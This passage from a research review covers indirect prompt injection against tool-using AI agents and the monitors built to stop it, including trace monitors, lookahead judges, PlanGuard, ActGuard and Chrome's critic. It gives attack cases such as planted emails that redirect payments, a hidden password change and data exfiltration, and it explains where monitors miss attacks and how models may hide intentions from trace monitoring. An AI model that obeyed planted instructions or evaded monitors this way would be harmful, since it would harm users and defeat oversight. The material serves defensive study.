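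When a model commits also depends on the type of decision. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that models settled on answers to easy recall questions early, but worked out answers to hard ones as they reasoned. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), unnecessary tool calls by Qwen3-4B were barely predictable before reasoning (0.08 on a measure where 1 is perfect) and much more predictable at the end of it (0.68). In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied models that decide whether to intervene, activations before the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC of only 0.66, compared with 0.997 when reasoning was off. A planted instruction that conflicts with the user's request is probably more like a hard question than an easy one, which would explain why so much is still undecided after the agent reads it.

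### Noticing an injection and deciding to follow it

An agent may discuss an injection without following it. In the banking states with mixed outcomes, most runs that complied mentioned the injection in their reasoning, but so did nearly half of those that resisted. The mention came early in both groups. An early mention therefore shows that the agent has noticed the instruction, but is weak evidence of whether it will comply.

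In one run, the agent treated the planted instruction as a note from the user. Halfway through its reasoning, it still sounded undecided between doing the user's task and changing a scheduled payment. The outcome was apparently already settled, because that run and all four continuations from the halfway point redirected the payment to the attacker's account.

In another run, the injection was an instruction to change the account password, and the agent never mentioned it in its reasoning. By the halfway point, the agent had looked for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. The agent then changed the password in that run and in all four of its continuations.

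Agents can also resist silently. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes principled rejection, where the agent recognises the planted instruction as illegitimate and declines it, from incidental bypass, where the agent carries on because the instruction doesn't fit what it is doing. The paper's measure of resistance counted both, so the results don't show how common each was. The difference matters because an agent that ignores an instruction only because it is irrelevant may follow one that fits the task better, such as the chained plan injections.

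### One run is a poor label

Benchmarks usually run each attacked task once and record whether the attack succeeded. If the agent complies with probability p, two runs of the same task have the same outcome with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.5, the outcomes match only half the time.

Jia and colleagues calculated how often two runs of Qwen3-8B would agree and how many runs with reasoning a majority vote would need to identify the more likely outcome with 90% probability.

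| Environment | Agreement without reasoning | Agreement with reasoning | Runs needed with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 95% | 83% | 3 |
| Slack | 93% | 77% | 7 |
| Workspace | 99% | 94% | 1 |
| Travel | 95% | 68% | 11 |

Without reasoning, one run was enough in all four environments, but Nemotron with reasoning needed 17 runs on the banking tasks. The number of runs needed rises quickly as the agent's compliance rate approaches 50%. If the agent complies 70% of the time on a single task, a majority vote needs nine runs to reach 90%.

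Overall attack success rates are more stable because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out. In the same experiments, these rates typically varied by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points between sets of runs. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reran 60 of its 155 attack cases twice and also found a fairly stable overall rate. In 16 of its 30 risk categories, the number of successful attacks was the same in all three runs, though different attacks may have succeeded each time.

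Small differences between overall rates are still unreliable. In the travel environment, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate by 4.6 points, but a comparison with one run per task would have shown an increase 14% of the time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found the same problem in tests of how well agents complete tasks. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

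Noisy labels also distort tests of monitors. For agents with reasoning, up to 21% of single runs in a given setting ended in the less likely outcome for their task. If a monitor sees only the inputs and correctly judges that an agent will probably comply, a benchmark will still mark it wrong whenever the agent resisted in the recorded run. Jia and colleagues therefore recommend running each task several times and labelling it with the share of runs in which the agent complied. To test whether a monitor gets any information from the reasoning itself, they compare its scores only between runs that started from the same state, because a monitor that sees only the inputs can do no better than guess there.

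## Monitors that read the reasoning trace

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may be able to stop a run before the agent acts, because part of the agent's decision can form while it reasons. The trace can also contain evidence that the input lacks, such as the agent's decision to replace an electricity supplier's account number. The monitor can help only if the agent writes down what influences it and the monitor detects the problem.

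### How AlignmentCheck works

Meta released a monitor of this kind, AlignmentCheck, in April 2025 as part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of tools for protecting agents. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) wrote in *LlamaFirewall* that Meta used the system in production but that AlignmentCheck itself was still experimental.

AlignmentCheck is a general-purpose language model prompted with a few worked examples. It receives the user's objective from the first prompt and the record of the run so far, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and output. Meta's *AlignmentCheck* page explains that the monitor compares this record with the objective and looks for contradictions or a change of goal. If the agent drifts from the objective, LlamaFirewall stops the agent from generating more text, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

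In a hypothetical example from Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, a user asks an agent for a beach holiday for less than $2,000. The agent opens a travel review page containing hidden instructions to summarise the user's chat history and send the summary to an outside address.

1. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier in LlamaFirewall, screens the page. If it recognises the attack, the system drops the page.
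2. If the classifier misses it, the agent reads the hidden text and starts to summarise the chat history.
3. AlignmentCheck compares this with the request for a holiday plan and stops the run before the agent sends anything.

Summarising a chat is harmless in itself, so a monitor that looked only for harmful actions could not act until the agent tried to send the summary. AlignmentCheck can act as soon as the agent's work no longer fits the request.

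### Results for AlignmentCheck and for the full system

*Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that AlignmentCheck detected 83% of the attacks in a Meta dataset, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. The dataset is private, so it is hard for outsiders to know how its attacks compare with those in public benchmarks.

In LlamaFirewall's best-known result, AlignmentCheck and Prompt Guard 2 together cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%, averaged over ten agents with different language models. *Securing Application-to-Application Traffic with AI/AGI/ML-Powered Virtual Firewalls* (Gentyala, 2025) lists the results for each part.

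| Defence | Attack success rate | User tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck alone | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

AlignmentCheck alone stopped about 84% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It also lowered the agents' task completion rate by 4.6 percentage points, or about one in ten of the tasks they would have finished. Prompt Guard 2 alone lowered it by only 0.7 points. For a developer who already used Prompt Guard 2, adding AlignmentCheck would reduce attack success from 7.5% to 1.75% but lower task completion by another 4.3 points.

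Giving up some completed tasks to block attacks looks less worthwhile for newer models. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) found that GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had low attack success rates on AgentDojo even without a monitor. The two self-monitoring methods it tested kept attack success near zero on these models, but the models completed slightly fewer tasks. Those lost tasks matter more when there are so few successful attacks to stop, at least until attackers find something more effective than AgentDojo's standard template.

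### A detector that did worse with the plan

Giving a detector the agent's plan doesn't always help. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate phone apps by looking at the screen and tapping. The agents had to choose an option from a list, such as the cheapest item or the highest-rated hotel. An attacker tried to make the agent choose a particular item by altering only content that an ordinary seller controls, such as the item's title or picture.

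An agent can finish such a task normally and still choose what the attacker wants. In one test on real shopping and travel apps, the agent made a choice in 72.4% of runs under the strongest attack, up from 42.0%. The attack steered it to the attacker's item in 45.8% of runs. The attacked agents searched and filtered less and chose sooner, so they seemed to have improved by the usual measure of completed tasks.

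Hu and colleagues then used a vision model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as a detector. One version received only the screen image, and the other also received the user's task and the agent's plan. The table gives the share of attacked cases that each version flagged. The plan figures and the last column are averages over eight combinations of agent software and model.

| Attack | Image only | Image and plan | Attacks that steered the choice |
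| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 18.2% | 2.7% | 15.0% |
| Escape | 21.2% | 2.2% | 11.9% |
| Fake Completion | 79.3% | 12.7% | 22.5% |
| Context Ignore | 97.0% | 64.5% | 41.4% |
| Combined | 99.7% | 68.0% | 41.8% |

Adding the plan made detection worse for every attack and all eight combinations. The average drop ranged from about 16 to 67 percentage points. Neither version flagged any clean screens, so the image-only detector's advantage didn't come from more false alarms.

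The two versions aren't directly comparable, though, because they had different instructions. The image-only detector had to decide whether the image contained an attack, while the other had to decide whether an attack had influenced the plan. If the agent ignored the planted text, "no" was a reasonable answer to the second question, but the benchmark counted it as a miss.

This can't explain all of the misses. Naive attacks steered the agent's choice 15.0% of the time, but the detector with the plan flagged only 2.7% of all naive attacks. Even if every attack it flagged had worked, it missed more than four in five of the successful ones, assuming its test cases were typical. The researchers suggest that the plan may have added noise or conflicting signals. Measuring the plan's own effect would require giving both versions of the detector the same question.

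### Predicting the run instead of the risk

A monitor that recognises dangerous situations can appear to predict what an agent will do. Suppose an agent starts four runs from each of two exposure states (points at which the planted text has just entered its context). It complies with the planted instruction in three runs from state A and one from state B. A monitor ignores the reasoning and scores every run from A at 0.8 and every run from B at 0.2.

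The four complying runs and four resisting runs form 16 pairs. In six pairs, both runs come from the same state, so their scores tie and count as half right. In nine of the other ten, the complying run comes from A and the resisting run from B, so the monitor ranks them correctly. The ordinary AUC is (9 + 6 × 0.5)/16 = 0.75, even though the monitor's scores don't separate A's one resisting run from its complying runs.

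Jia and colleagues separate these two abilities with a within-state AUC, which uses only pairs of runs from the same state. The ordinary, pooled AUC is a weighted average:

AUC_pooled = κ × AUC_within + (1 − κ) × AUC_between,

where κ is the share of pairs that come from the same state. In the example, this is 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.75. With ten states like A and ten like B, the pooled AUC would still be 0.75, but fewer than 4% of the pairs would share a state. In a benchmark with many tasks, the pooled AUC therefore depends almost entirely on how well a monitor ranks situations by risk.

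Jia and colleagues tested monitors on AgentDojo's banking tasks after Qwen3-8B had written 30% of its reasoning. GPT-4o had a pooled AUC of 0.58 but a within-state AUC of only about 0.5. Its pooled AUC rose to 0.64 when the researchers replaced each of its scores with the average for that state, so the differences in its scores between traces from the same state had made its overall ranking worse. DeepSeek-v4-flash, with its own reasoning switched on, had a pooled AUC of 0.76 and a within-state AUC of 0.74, so it could often distinguish runs that had begun identically.

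### The decision ceiling

No monitor can reliably predict an outcome that is still undecided. To find the highest within-state AUC a monitor could reach, Jia and colleagues returned to the experiment in which the agent continued four times from partial reasoning. They treated the share of continuations that complied as a monitor's score. The within-state AUC of that score is the decision ceiling.

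The reason is simple. Suppose two runs from the same state have chances q₁ and q₂ of complying, given what the agent has written so far. If a monitor ranks the first run higher, the chance that it is right minus the chance that it is wrong is

q₁(1 − q₂) − q₂(1 − q₁) = q₁ − q₂.

A monitor therefore does best by ranking the run with the higher chance first. With chances of 0.8 and 0.2, it would be right 64% of the time and wrong 4%, and in the other 32% both runs would end the same way. Four continuations give only a rough estimate of each chance, which lowers the measured ceiling, so a good monitor can occasionally score slightly above it.

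The table gives within-state AUCs for Qwen3-8B on the banking tasks.

| Monitor | 30% of reasoning | 50% | 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision ceiling | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, no reasoning | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, with reasoning | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

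Jia and colleagues made similar comparisons on the Slack tasks and with Qwen3-14B as the agent. The two weak monitors, GPT-4o and DeepSeek without reasoning, were significantly below the ceiling in 15 of 15 comparisons, by 0.09 to 0.28. The three strong monitors were significantly below it in 3 of 18. They may still have been below it in the other 15, since each comparison covered only 32 to 39 states and some sizeable gaps, such as GPT-5's 0.11 at the 30% mark, didn't reach significance.

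When the weak monitors missed an attack, the evidence was often in the reasoning they had read. In 33 of the banking runs where the agent complied, all four continuations from the halfway point of its reasoning also complied. Both weak monitors rated the risk below 30 out of 100 in 9 of these 33 runs, although the agent had discussed the planted instruction in 7 of the 9. In another case, the agent considered whether the attacker's account number was a separate account or a typing error. Both weak monitors rated the risk as almost zero, while all three strong monitors flagged the run.

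A better prompt also helped. When DeepSeek (without reasoning) had to predict the agent's next tool call first, its gap on the banking tasks shrank from 0.22–0.25 to 0.08–0.11. Some of the apparent difference between weak and strong models may therefore come from using the same prompt for all of them.

These results overstate how well the monitors would perform, because each monitor received a description of the planted instruction along with the trace and only had to judge whether the agent would carry it out. A real monitor such as AlignmentCheck also has to discover that there is a planted instruction.

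A real monitor also can't detect when the agent is 30% of the way through its reasoning, and how much warning it can give varies with the task. On the banking tasks, where a typical trace was 1,432 tokens long, every monitor had an AUC of only 0.56 to 0.62 after 512 tokens, and the strong monitors reached 0.81 to 0.82 after 1,024. On the Slack tasks, the strong monitors were already at 0.77 to 0.78 after 256 tokens.

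### Judging simulated next actions

A lookahead monitor lets the agent continue from its partial reasoning several times and examines what it does. Jia and colleagues tested a version with four continuations. For each one, a second model, the judge, read the user's request, the tool result with the planted text, and the agent's tool calls, then estimated the chance that the calls followed a planted instruction. The judge's input did not identify which instruction an outsider had planted. The monitor's score was the average of the four estimates.

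With GPT-5 as the judge, the lookahead monitor was within 0.01 to 0.04 of the ceiling and never significantly below it in nine comparisons. With Claude Opus 4.8, it was significantly below in one of nine. With GPT-4o, the monitor did badly and was below the ceiling in all nine, because GPT-4o couldn't tell planted actions from requested ones. When the researchers told GPT-4o what the planted instruction was, the monitor came within 0.06 of the ceiling.

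The monitor used the same four continuations that defined the ceiling, so a perfect judge would have matched the ceiling automatically. This makes the strong results less surprising. The experiment mainly shows that GPT-5 and Claude can recognise a planted action when shown one. Nobody has yet tested the lookahead monitor on an agent while it works.

Lookahead is also expensive, because each check takes four partial runs of the agent and four calls to the judge, while a monitor that reads the trace needs one call. Even a single continuation gave an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77 at the 30% mark, so a developer could save money by running fewer than four. The developer also needs permission to restart the model from its own partial reasoning, which some companies don't allow.

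Following the agent over several steps also requires a safe copy of its environment, because without one, payments made during the simulation would actually go through. A simpler version judged only the tool calls in the current step, so it needed no copy. It performed significantly below the ceiling in three of nine comparisons.

On the Slack tasks, the judges raised some questionable alarms. In some continuations, the agent read every channel. The user's task required this, but it was also the first step of the attacker's goal. In others, the agent forwarded an article with the planted text still in it. The benchmark counted this as harmless, although it would spread the attack to new readers.

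A judge that waits for the agent's tool call does at least as well. GPT-5 and Claude identified planted calls with an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00. Waiting for the call gives no advance warning, but a defender who can block it then may not need any.

### The password change that the trace never mentions

Even a monitor that reads the reasoning well can miss manipulation that the reasoning doesn't mention. In the banking run with a planted instruction to change the account password, the first half of the agent's reasoning expressed doubts about the user's message but never mentioned a password or the planted text. The agent still changed the password in the original run and in all four continuations.

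All six trace monitors that Jia and colleagues used rated this text's risk near zero, even though they were given the planted instruction. The lookahead judges rated the agent almost certain to comply, because the continuations included the password changes.

Five identical outcomes don't prove that the first half of the reasoning fully determined the outcome. If the true chance of compliance were 80%, all five runs would still comply about a third of the time. But a risk estimate near zero was clearly wrong.

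The reason the agent complied is less clear. The planted instruction may already have been influencing the agent without appearing in the trace. Or the agent may have first talked itself out of the user's request, which left the password change as the only clear task in its context. In the second case, the trace would be an accurate record of an unfinished decision. Resampling can't distinguish between these explanations, since both predict the same continuations.

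The case wasn't unique. Jia and colleagues looked at runs in which, at the 30% mark, all continuations complied but both of the strong monitors they compared rated the risk as low. In 3 of 6 such runs on the banking tasks and 6 of 9 on Slack, the agent had not mentioned the planted text, so a better monitor would not have found it in the trace either.

### Whether the trace reflects what drives the action

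Trace monitoring assumes that a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what leads the model to act. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists faithfulness as one of five conditions for useful monitoring. The other four are that the model needs written reasoning for complex tasks, that people can read the reasoning, that the monitor catches harmful behaviour in it, and that the trace adds information beyond what the model's actions show.

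The resampling experiments are some evidence for the assumption. Runs from the same state became easier to predict as the agent wrote more, which would not have happened if the reasoning only described a decision already made. The text therefore influences what the agent does next, but it doesn't always state everything that influences the agent, as the password case shows.

Some practical evidence also comes from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said afterwards that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, and it concerns agents that misbehaved without instructions from an outsider.

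Other results count against the assumption. When Esakkiraja and colleagues changed models' choices by altering internal activations, the reasoning often justified the new choice, so a monitor would have read reasons that had little to do with the real cause. Training that penalises particular content in the trace can also lead a model to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour, according to 2025 research by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, cited by Davies and Bearman. Attackers can also influence what appears in a trace, so a reassuring trace is weaker evidence when an agent has read untrusted text.

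The newest models seem harder to monitor. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and said the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google described the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", though it found the traces still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman collected these statements from the companies' safety reports, which mostly rely on private tests that outsiders can't repeat. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down can presumably also weigh a planted instruction without the trace showing it.

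Monitoring is harder still for outside developers, who often receive only a summary of the trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may leave out hesitation and changes of mind, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The agent's hesitation was the clue in the case of the possible typing error.

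A monitor that reads a model's internal activations would not depend on text. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a monitor of this kind reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 28.5% to 17.5% for the open model gpt-oss, without reducing the number of ordinary tasks the model completed. But in tests by Jia and colleagues, activations didn't give earlier warning. In the first fifth of the reasoning, classifiers that used activations were no better than simple word-based classifiers at distinguishing between runs that began from the same state. This method also requires access to the model's internals, which most developers who build on commercial models don't have.

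### Faithful traces and poor monitors

Even a faithful trace is useful only if the monitor judges it correctly. Li and colleagues tested how well monitors do this, using three open models that analysed code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models received the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and had to label each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury's labels for the smallest open model were right 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time.

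The jury was too lenient. Across all three models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When it was required to quote evidence from the code, it accepted almost no analyses. Two human experts with the same material agreed moderately well, so the task was possible.

In a second experiment, a monitor had to detect when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer. It succeeded on a small set of cases, but so did a simple rule that looked only at the final answer, so the monitor's success was not evidence that the trace had helped or was faithful. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers need separate evidence for faithfulness and for a monitor's ability to detect a given behaviour. Neither experiment involved planted instructions, but the same reasoning applies to AlignmentCheck. Its AgentDojo results show that it stops attacks, but not how much it relied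 on the reasoning and how much on the tool calls it also reads.

### Sincere reasoning from a false premise

An agent that believes a false statement can write an honest trace. In the electricity bill example, the agent's reasoning is readable, actually causes the payment, and serves the user's stated objective throughout. AlignmentCheck looks for a departure from that objective and would find none.

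The same problem arises when an attacker changes the agent's criteria. A spam filter that applies a spammer's definition of spam will still openly explain its verdict in terms of spam. On the phone apps in DIBench, some users asked for a suitable item without saying what would make it suitable, so every item on the list was acceptable, including the attacker's.

The monitor may also accept the false premise. In one of the code analyses that Li and colleagues studied, a model argued fluently but wrongly that hidden characters in a text would make a program reserve too little memory. In fact, all of the functions involved stop reading at the same character. The jury accepted the argument unanimously, despite having the code and the reference answer. A monitor that checks an agent's reasoning about a bank account usually has no reference answer, and if it reads the planted email for context,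 it has the same false evidence as the agent.

A monitor could instead pick out the facts on which an action depends and check where each came from. In the electricity case, the trace would show that the new account number came only from an email. The monitor could then hold the payment until someone confirmed the number with the supplier. It would have to do the same whenever a supplier really did change banks.

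## Comparing actions with a plan made from the user's request alone

A monitor that reads the same emails as the agent can accept the same false statements. One alternative is to create a reference plan before the agent opens any email, and then compare the agent's actions with it. The reference plan is a set of expected actions derived from the user's request without any untrusted content. An action has plan consistency if it fits this plan.

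This check is good at stopping an agent from using a tool the request didn't call for. It is much weaker when the agent has to get details, or the steps themselves, from outside material.

### A planner that never opens the mailbox

PlanGuard, which Gong and Deng published in April 2026, gets its reference plan from an isolated planner. The planner is a language model that reads only the user's request I and the descriptions of the available tools T, and it produces a set of actions

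S = P(I, T).

Emails and web pages are not among the inputs, so nothing an outsider writes there can change S. The agent still reads that text, so its actions can go wrong.

Outsiders sometimes write tool descriptions too, and the planner does read those. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes a planner that receives the tools in two lists, one of tools that a poisoned description may have influenced and one of all the others. The planner must choose its next tool from a single list.

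Isolation gives stronger protection if the agent must follow the plan than if its actions are only compared with the plan. Dongol (2026) analysed such agents mathematically in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. A trusted planner fixes the tool calls in advance, a language model carries out steps such as summarising, and an ordinary program allows or denies each call. Dongol calls such an agent relatively secure if anything it leaks could also have leaked with a model that never obeys planted text.

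One of Dongol's theorems shows how to guarantee this for any plan. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the program must permanently withdraw every tool that planted text could call. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.

The guarantee limits what the agent can do, since an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to it. The guarantee also covers only leaks of information, so it doesn't prevent a payment to the wrong account. And it doesn't apply to agents that choose each tool call as they go, like the one in the electricity bill example.

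### How PlanGuard checks an action

PlanGuard lets the agent choose its own actions and checks each one before it runs:

1. The isolated planner writes the reference set. Each entry has a tool name and arguments.
2. When the agent proposes a tool call, PlanGuard holds it and records the reasoning that the agent wrote beforehand.
3. If the call exactly matches an entry in the set, PlanGuard allows it.
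4. If the tool isn't in the set at all, PlanGuard blocks the call.
5. If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, another language model, the intent verifier, decides. It reads the request, the reference set, the proposed call and the agent's reasoning.

If a user asks for only a summary and the agent tries to send an email, PlanGuard blocks the call in step 4. Step 5 handles harmless differences that an exact comparison would reject, such as the planner writing a date as "last_week" and the agent writing it as "lastweek".

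Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, the benchmark of single-exchange attacks. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the planner and the verifier.

| Measure | No defence | Rules alone | Rules and verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, direct harm | 56.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, data theft | 88.7% | 0% | 0% |
| False positives, direct harm | – | 27.0% | 1.0% |
| False positives, data theft | – | 38.0% | 3.3% |

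PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate, averaged over the two kinds of attack, from 72.8% to 0%. The starting rate was high partly because Gong and Deng had told the agent, "If the tool's return contains a command, you MUST execute it." They wanted to test PlanGuard without help from the model's own safety training. This is a sensible way to test it, but an ordinary agent would benefit less from PlanGuard.

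The 0% also doesn't show that the verifier can recognise harmful differences in arguments. InjecAgent has no attacks that use the tool the user needs, so the rules alone stopped every attack and none reached the verifier. A verifier that approved every call it saw would have achieved the same 0%, with fewer false positives. The experiment does show that the verifier tolerates harmless differences.

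### Contaminated reasoning in step 5

The isolation ends at step 5, because the verifier reads reasoning that the agent may have written after reading planted text. In the electricity bill example, the agent's explanation that a newer message replaces the old account number would go directly to the verifier.

Gong and Deng consider an attacker who tries to reach the verifier through the arguments of a tool call. They argue this would be difficult, because the agent would have to copy the attacker's text precisely and because fields such as dates and amounts don't accept free text. The agent's reasoning is free text, so neither obstacle protects it. PlanGuard could withhold the reasoning from the verifier, but the verifier would then have less evidence that an unusual tool-call argument was harmless.

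Using one model for every role may be another weakness. *PlanFlip* (2026), a study of attacks on the planning phase of multi-agent systems, tested two ways to detect an altered plan. In the first, the model that wrote the plan compared each subtask with the original goal. This caught at most 25% of the attacks on models with a blind spot for them. The second method compared the plan with one from a different model, and caught 71% to 89% of the attacks on GPT-4o and all of those on Llama-3.3-70B. The first method did well on some other models when the attack openly replaced the goal, so the two methods complement each other.

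### No account number to compare

For the request "pay this month's electricity bill", an isolated planner would probably list a mailbox search and a payment to the electricity supplier. It can't fill in the amount or the account number, because its input doesn't include the bill.

The agent then reads the planted note and proposes to pay 84 euros to the attacker's account. The payment tool is in the reference set but the arguments differ, so the call goes to the intent verifier. A payment to the supplier's real account would go there too. The attack succeeds if the verifier approves account numbers that the agent found in emails, but if it rejects them, the agent can't pay bills that arrive by email.

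Gong and Deng acknowledge this limitation with almost the same example, "Pay the bill in the email". Their planner can confirm that a payment is expected, but it has no correct account number to compare with the agent's. They suggest extracting such details with fixed rules in future. Those rules would need a trustworthy source, since the mailbox contains both the real number and the false one.

*Trident* (2026) uses company records as the trusted source. In its main example, an employee asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email, which contains a planted line giving new bank details. The agent may pay only an account that it has looked up in the company's vendor records, so it can't use the account number from the email. The email can still influence which approved vendor gets paid and how much, up to $5,000. The defense also depends on somebody keeping the vendor records correct.

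### Predicting only the next tools

A plan for a whole task becomes unreliable as the task gets longer. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, proposed a check that predicts one step at a time and treats a surprise as a reason to investigate. It works as follows:

1. With every tool call, the agent also names one to three tools that it expects to use next.
2. When the agent proposes its next call, ActGuard checks whether the tool is one of those it named.
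3. If the tool is unexpected, ActGuard looks for passages in earlier tool results that may have caused the agent to choose it.
4. If the tool is expected, ActGuard looks for the passages that the arguments came from, such as the email that contained an account number.
5. A separate model, the verifier, reads these passages and decides whether any of them is an injection. If none is, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, ActGuard hides the malicious passages and the agent chooses again.

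In step 3, a small language model estimates how likely each tool is with and without a given passage. Let f be the unexpected tool and g the most likely of the expected ones. Leaving aside an adjustment for the length of tool names, the passage's score is

Δ = ln[p(f with) / p(f without)] − ln[p(g with) / p(g without)].

Suppose the agent unexpectedly tries to send an email instead of making a payment. Removing one passage from the context lowers the email tool's probability from 60% to 10% and raises the payment tool's from 20% to 70%. The passage's score is ln 6 − ln(2/7) ≈ 3.04. Any passage with a score above zero goes to the verifier.

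Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard on 60 open-ended tasks and 560 attack cases, which Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) had published in *AgentDyn*.

| Agent model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 46.7% | 35.4% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ActGuard | 48.3% | 47.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 5.0% | 7.7% | 14.1% |
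| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ActGuard | 26.7% | 26.1% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 70.0% | 67.7% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ActGuard | 60.0% | 57.5% | 0% |

The GPT-4o-mini results are strong, but the auditing probably isn't responsible for all of the improvement, because Gemini completed five times as many tasks with ActGuard even when there was no attack to stop. ActGuard also gives the agent a new prompt, which tells it to keep using tools until the task is done and never to follow outside instructions that change its goal. That prompt probably accounts for some of the extra completed tasks, and perhaps some of the drop in attack success. DeepSeek seldom followed the attacks even without ActGuard, which lowered its task completion rate by ten percentage points.

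When Wang and colleagues removed the argument check, the attack success rate on the everyday-life tasks rose from 3.0% to 24.5%. Comparing only tool names, which is enough on InjecAgent, would therefore miss many attacks on these tasks.

ActGuard would still probably allow the electricity payment. The agent would expect to use the payment tool. The argument check would trace the account number to the planted note, but the verifier's instructions include a very similar sentence, telling the reader what account to use for a bill, as an example of harmless text. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor with a similar rule that the mere presence of someone's bank account number isn't an injection. Both rules make sense because real bills contain account numbers.

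### A prediction made after reading the planted text

ActGuard's predictions come from the agent it is checking, so planted text can affect them once the agent has read it. But the agent predicts its next tool before it sees the result of its current call. If a mailbox search returns planted text, the agent has already predicted its following call before reading that text. If it then immediately obeyed the text by calling an unrelated tool, it would trigger an audit.

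The agent makes its next prediction after it has read the text. If the attack takes effect one step later, the agent could list the attacker's tool as expected and then call it. Wang and colleagues allow for such delays by counting an attack as successful if it causes the attacker's action at any later step. ActGuard prompts the agent not to list tools that serve an unrelated goal from outside content, but a manipulated agent may not recognise the goal as unrelated, which would leave the argument check as the only protection.

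Wang and colleagues found that the agent's predictions were right 59% to 72% of the time without an attack, depending on the model, and 54% to 70% of the time under attack. The small drop is encouraging, but an agent whose actions match its predictions may still have been manipulated, since planted text could change both in the same way. Wang and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to get past ActGuard, one that repeated the planted text many times and one that instructed the verifier to treat it as harmless. Neither raised the attack success rate, but they weren't designed to influence the predictions.

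By these figures, blocking every unexpected tool would stop about a third of ordinary steps, which is why ActGuard doesn't do so. Plans for the whole task did far worse, matching what happened in 10% to 16% of cases without an attack and in none under attack. But a longer plan has more chances to be wrong. If an agent takes seven steps and each prediction has an independent 70% chance of being right, all seven will be right about 8% of the time.

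Tests of Progent reported in *Trident* give more direct evidence of the danger. Progent is a defence in which a language model writes access rules from the user's request and updates them as tool results arrive. In the tests, planted text could cause the model to widen the rules. When the researchers approved every update, attacks succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs, compared with 12.9% to 68.1% without a defence.

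### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google announced a related check for its Chrome browser in December 2025. The User Alignment Critic is a separate model, built with Gemini, that judges each action the agent's main model proposes, but it doesn't use a reference plan. According to Parker, it decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal and receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content.

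The critic can veto any action that doesn't fit the goal. It then sends feedback to the main model, which revises its plan and can return control to the user after repeated failures. A variant of the critic also judges whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent may visit it. The feedback lets an agent recover from a mistaken veto by finding another way to do the task, but a manipulated agent might also use it to find a version of the harmful action that the critic allows.

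Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the main model, but argues that it also has a simpler job, since it only has to approve or reject an action. The lack of context could still lead it to reject legitimate actions or approve harmful ones. Suppose a shop emails the customer a code to enter at the checkout. The agent has to open the mailbox in the middle of the purchase, and a critic that can't see the shop's page may reject that step. In the electricity bill example, the agent is supposed to make a payment, so the critic would have no grounds to reject one.

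Chrome relies on the user as well as the critic in such cases. The agent is supposed to ask before it completes a purchase or payment. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same arrangement in August 2026, with a critic that still analyses only metadata and a person who approves financial transactions.

An attacker can still influence the critic indirectly, because the main model reads the web page before it chooses the action that the critic judges. Parker claims only that the web can't poison the critic directly. Neither Google post includes figures for how many attacks the critic stops or how often it vetoes a harmless action, so its performance can't be compared with PlanGuard's or ActGuard's.

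### When the plan has to change

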